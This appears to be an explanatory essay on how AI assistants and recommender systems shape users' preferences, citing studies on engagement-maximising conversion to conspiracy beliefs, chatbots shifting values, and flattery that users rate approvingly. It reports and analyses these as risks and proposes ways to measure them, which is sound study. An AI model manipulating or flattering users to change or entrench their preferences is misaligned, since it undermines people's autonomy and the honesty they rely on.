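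Letting people's preferences at each moment decide can reward manipulation, even though it seems respectful. Suppose an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, and seeing one would make him a believer. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first is worth −100 to him. Once he believes them, each further one is worth 100. The total after three rounds is +100, so an AI that maximises the sum of his satisfaction in each round will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective. If the AI instead scores every round by Bob's final preferences, even the first theory counts as +100, so a single round is enough to favour converting him.

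We might therefore use the preferences Bob had at the start. This works well if he starts as a sceptic. But if he already believes the theories when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep showing them to him, and if he begins to doubt them, it will try to restore his belief. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that acted on his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

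Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find problems with all of them. One uses the preferences the person would have had without the AI, which is close to Armstrong's remedy. It allows people to change naturally, but doesn't count it as a benefit when a therapy chatbot or a teacher improves what someone wants. It wouldn't save the poet either, because he would have had the same ambition without the AI. Another standard has the AI consider only the immediate future, so that it can't plan to change anyone. But the AI may then choose clickbait, which gets attention now and loses people's trust later.

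Their most cautious standard lets the AI act only if every possible version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer disagree so completely that the AI could do nothing for him.

We can't work out which Bob is right from the mathematics, because the same numbers also fit a different case. Suppose a boy hates reading, but would love it and be glad of the change if somebody got him started. Most people would want him to start. To treat him differently from Bob, an AI needs some view about which ways of changing people are acceptable.

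### Experiments on influence

A five-minute conversation can change whom people say they want to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of that choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

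Most of the gap between the two groups came from the people who talked to a stranger. Of the 415 people in that group, the share choosing an AI fell from 62% to 45.5%. Of the 529 who talked to an AI, 68% had chosen one beforehand, so their overall preference hardly changed. The two questions differed, since the second concerned a future experience, but the comparison suggests that talking to a stranger changed people's preferences more than talking to an AI did.

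Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The table shows the share of people who said they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and the share who said they would choose a human, at the start and end of the trial. People could choose both.

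| Topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups started at different levels, but the difference between personal and impersonal topics remained when the researchers allowed for this. The study recorded what people said they would choose, so it doesn't show whether anybody talked to friends less. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, those who stayed to the end may have liked the chatbot more than most people would.

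An AI can also shift people's priorities without recommending anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some participants chatted for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without favouring any value or decision. The others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. On a questionnaire straight afterwards, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than those who had read the list, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the model. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone faced without AI.

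A temporary shift in preferences can still have lasting effects if someone makes a decision during it. If Dana talks to an assistant about a job offer in another city and accepts it before the conversation ends, she may have given her career more weight than she would have the next morning.

Recommender systems can treat behaviour that the platform itself caused as evidence of people's tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a good cause. The recommendation algorithm learned from how users responded, and their feeds and engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. The experiment did not measure whether users' preferences had changed.

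### Discovering what one values

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell point out that people often talk about their values as something they can be wrong about, as when someone says they thought they wanted something until they tried it. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, people have beliefs about their own values and use feelings such as pleasure and disgust as evidence to update those beliefs.

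They give the example of eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. You enjoy the taste, so you conclude you like them. Then somebody tells you they are ant larvae, and your disgust makes you less sure. Somebody else says they are very healthy, which counts in their favour because you already value health. Later, you decide the disgust was an automatic reaction to insects and is weak evidence of what you value, so you give it less weight.

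Your opinion has changed several times without anyone manipulating you. If an assistant had told you about the larvae, it would have influenced you by giving you a relevant fact. A rule against all influence would have forbidden it from telling you.

A critic objected that people's desires may shift as they learn and think without converging on anything we could call their true values. Wentworth and Lorell accept that some beliefs people hold about their values may not correspond to anything real. If so, an AI can't always tell discovery from manipulation by checking whether someone has moved closer to their true values. It has to look at how the change came about.

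One clue is whether the AI was trying to produce a particular answer. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince, with Socratic inquiry, and argues that inquiry is the model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. This is a sensible aim for an assistant, but the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had no position to defend and still shifted people's priorities. Designers therefore also need to measure an assistant's effects on its users.

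They could do so by varying things that shouldn't matter. Suppose an assistant describes two holidays to many users, choosing the order at random for each user. If 60% choose a cottage holiday when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the order alone determines the choice of at least one user in five. Such a test can show that an assistant is influencing people in ways unrelated to the merits of the options, though it can't show which users would have chosen differently.

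*DeliberationBench* (2026) tests whether discussing proposals with a language model changes people's minds in similar ways to a deliberative poll, in which people study balanced information about the same proposals and discuss them with one another before giving their views. Similar changes would be reassuring, but a group could move in the right direction overall even if the AI had flattered some of its members into agreeing.

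An AI shouldn't rely on people's approval to tell whether its influence on them is harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, judge moral questions for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me".

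Later regret is better evidence, but its absence proves little, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would be grateful for his conversion. The assistant could also tell Dana how it had influenced her and see whether she still held her new view. Learning that she took up pottery because the assistant suggested a class and she enjoyed it should make no difference, but she might well reconsider if she learned that the assistant had hidden every alternative.

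The month-long trial shows how hard the distinction can be to make in practice. In the earlier experiments, people rated an AI as more supportive after a five-minute chat than they had expected, so some may have discovered that they liked confiding in it. But in the trial, people were more likely to choose an AI at the end if ChatGPT had often told them that their feelings were valid. That validation could have been good listening or flattery, and the association doesn't show that it caused their choice.

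### Observing, asking and predicting over time

An assistant that learns by observing Dana influences her as soon as it acts on what it sees, even though observation seems the least intrusive method. If it shops for her, it can produce the behaviour that seems to confirm its predictions, like the pantry that kept ordering Doritos. It can reduce this problem by sometimes leaving the shopping to her, or by offering her a wider choice.

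Asking gives the most up-to-date evidence, and Dana can mention a change that hasn't yet affected her behaviour. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambles showed that the way someone asks can shape the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats asking as an intervention in how preferences form. The assistant can ask important questions in more than one way and treat a change in the answer as a sign that Dana hasn't made up her mind.

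Answers to general questions may stay valid for a long time. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed people statements they had written roughly two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave. 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences, even though many had since begun using AI much more often. But it is easier to agree with your own old statement than to write a new one, and the result is weak evidence about preferences that depend on someone's health, job or relationships.

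A prediction that Dana never sees can't influence what she says she wants. But predictions can go out of date without anyone noticing, because an assistant that makes all her decisions can't learn from her choices. If it has ordered her dinner every night for a year, it has a record of its own predictions but may have no evidence that her tastes have changed. It therefore needs to let her make some decisions herself, including some it is confident it can predict, and to ask about her preferences again after events such as a new job or a bereavement.
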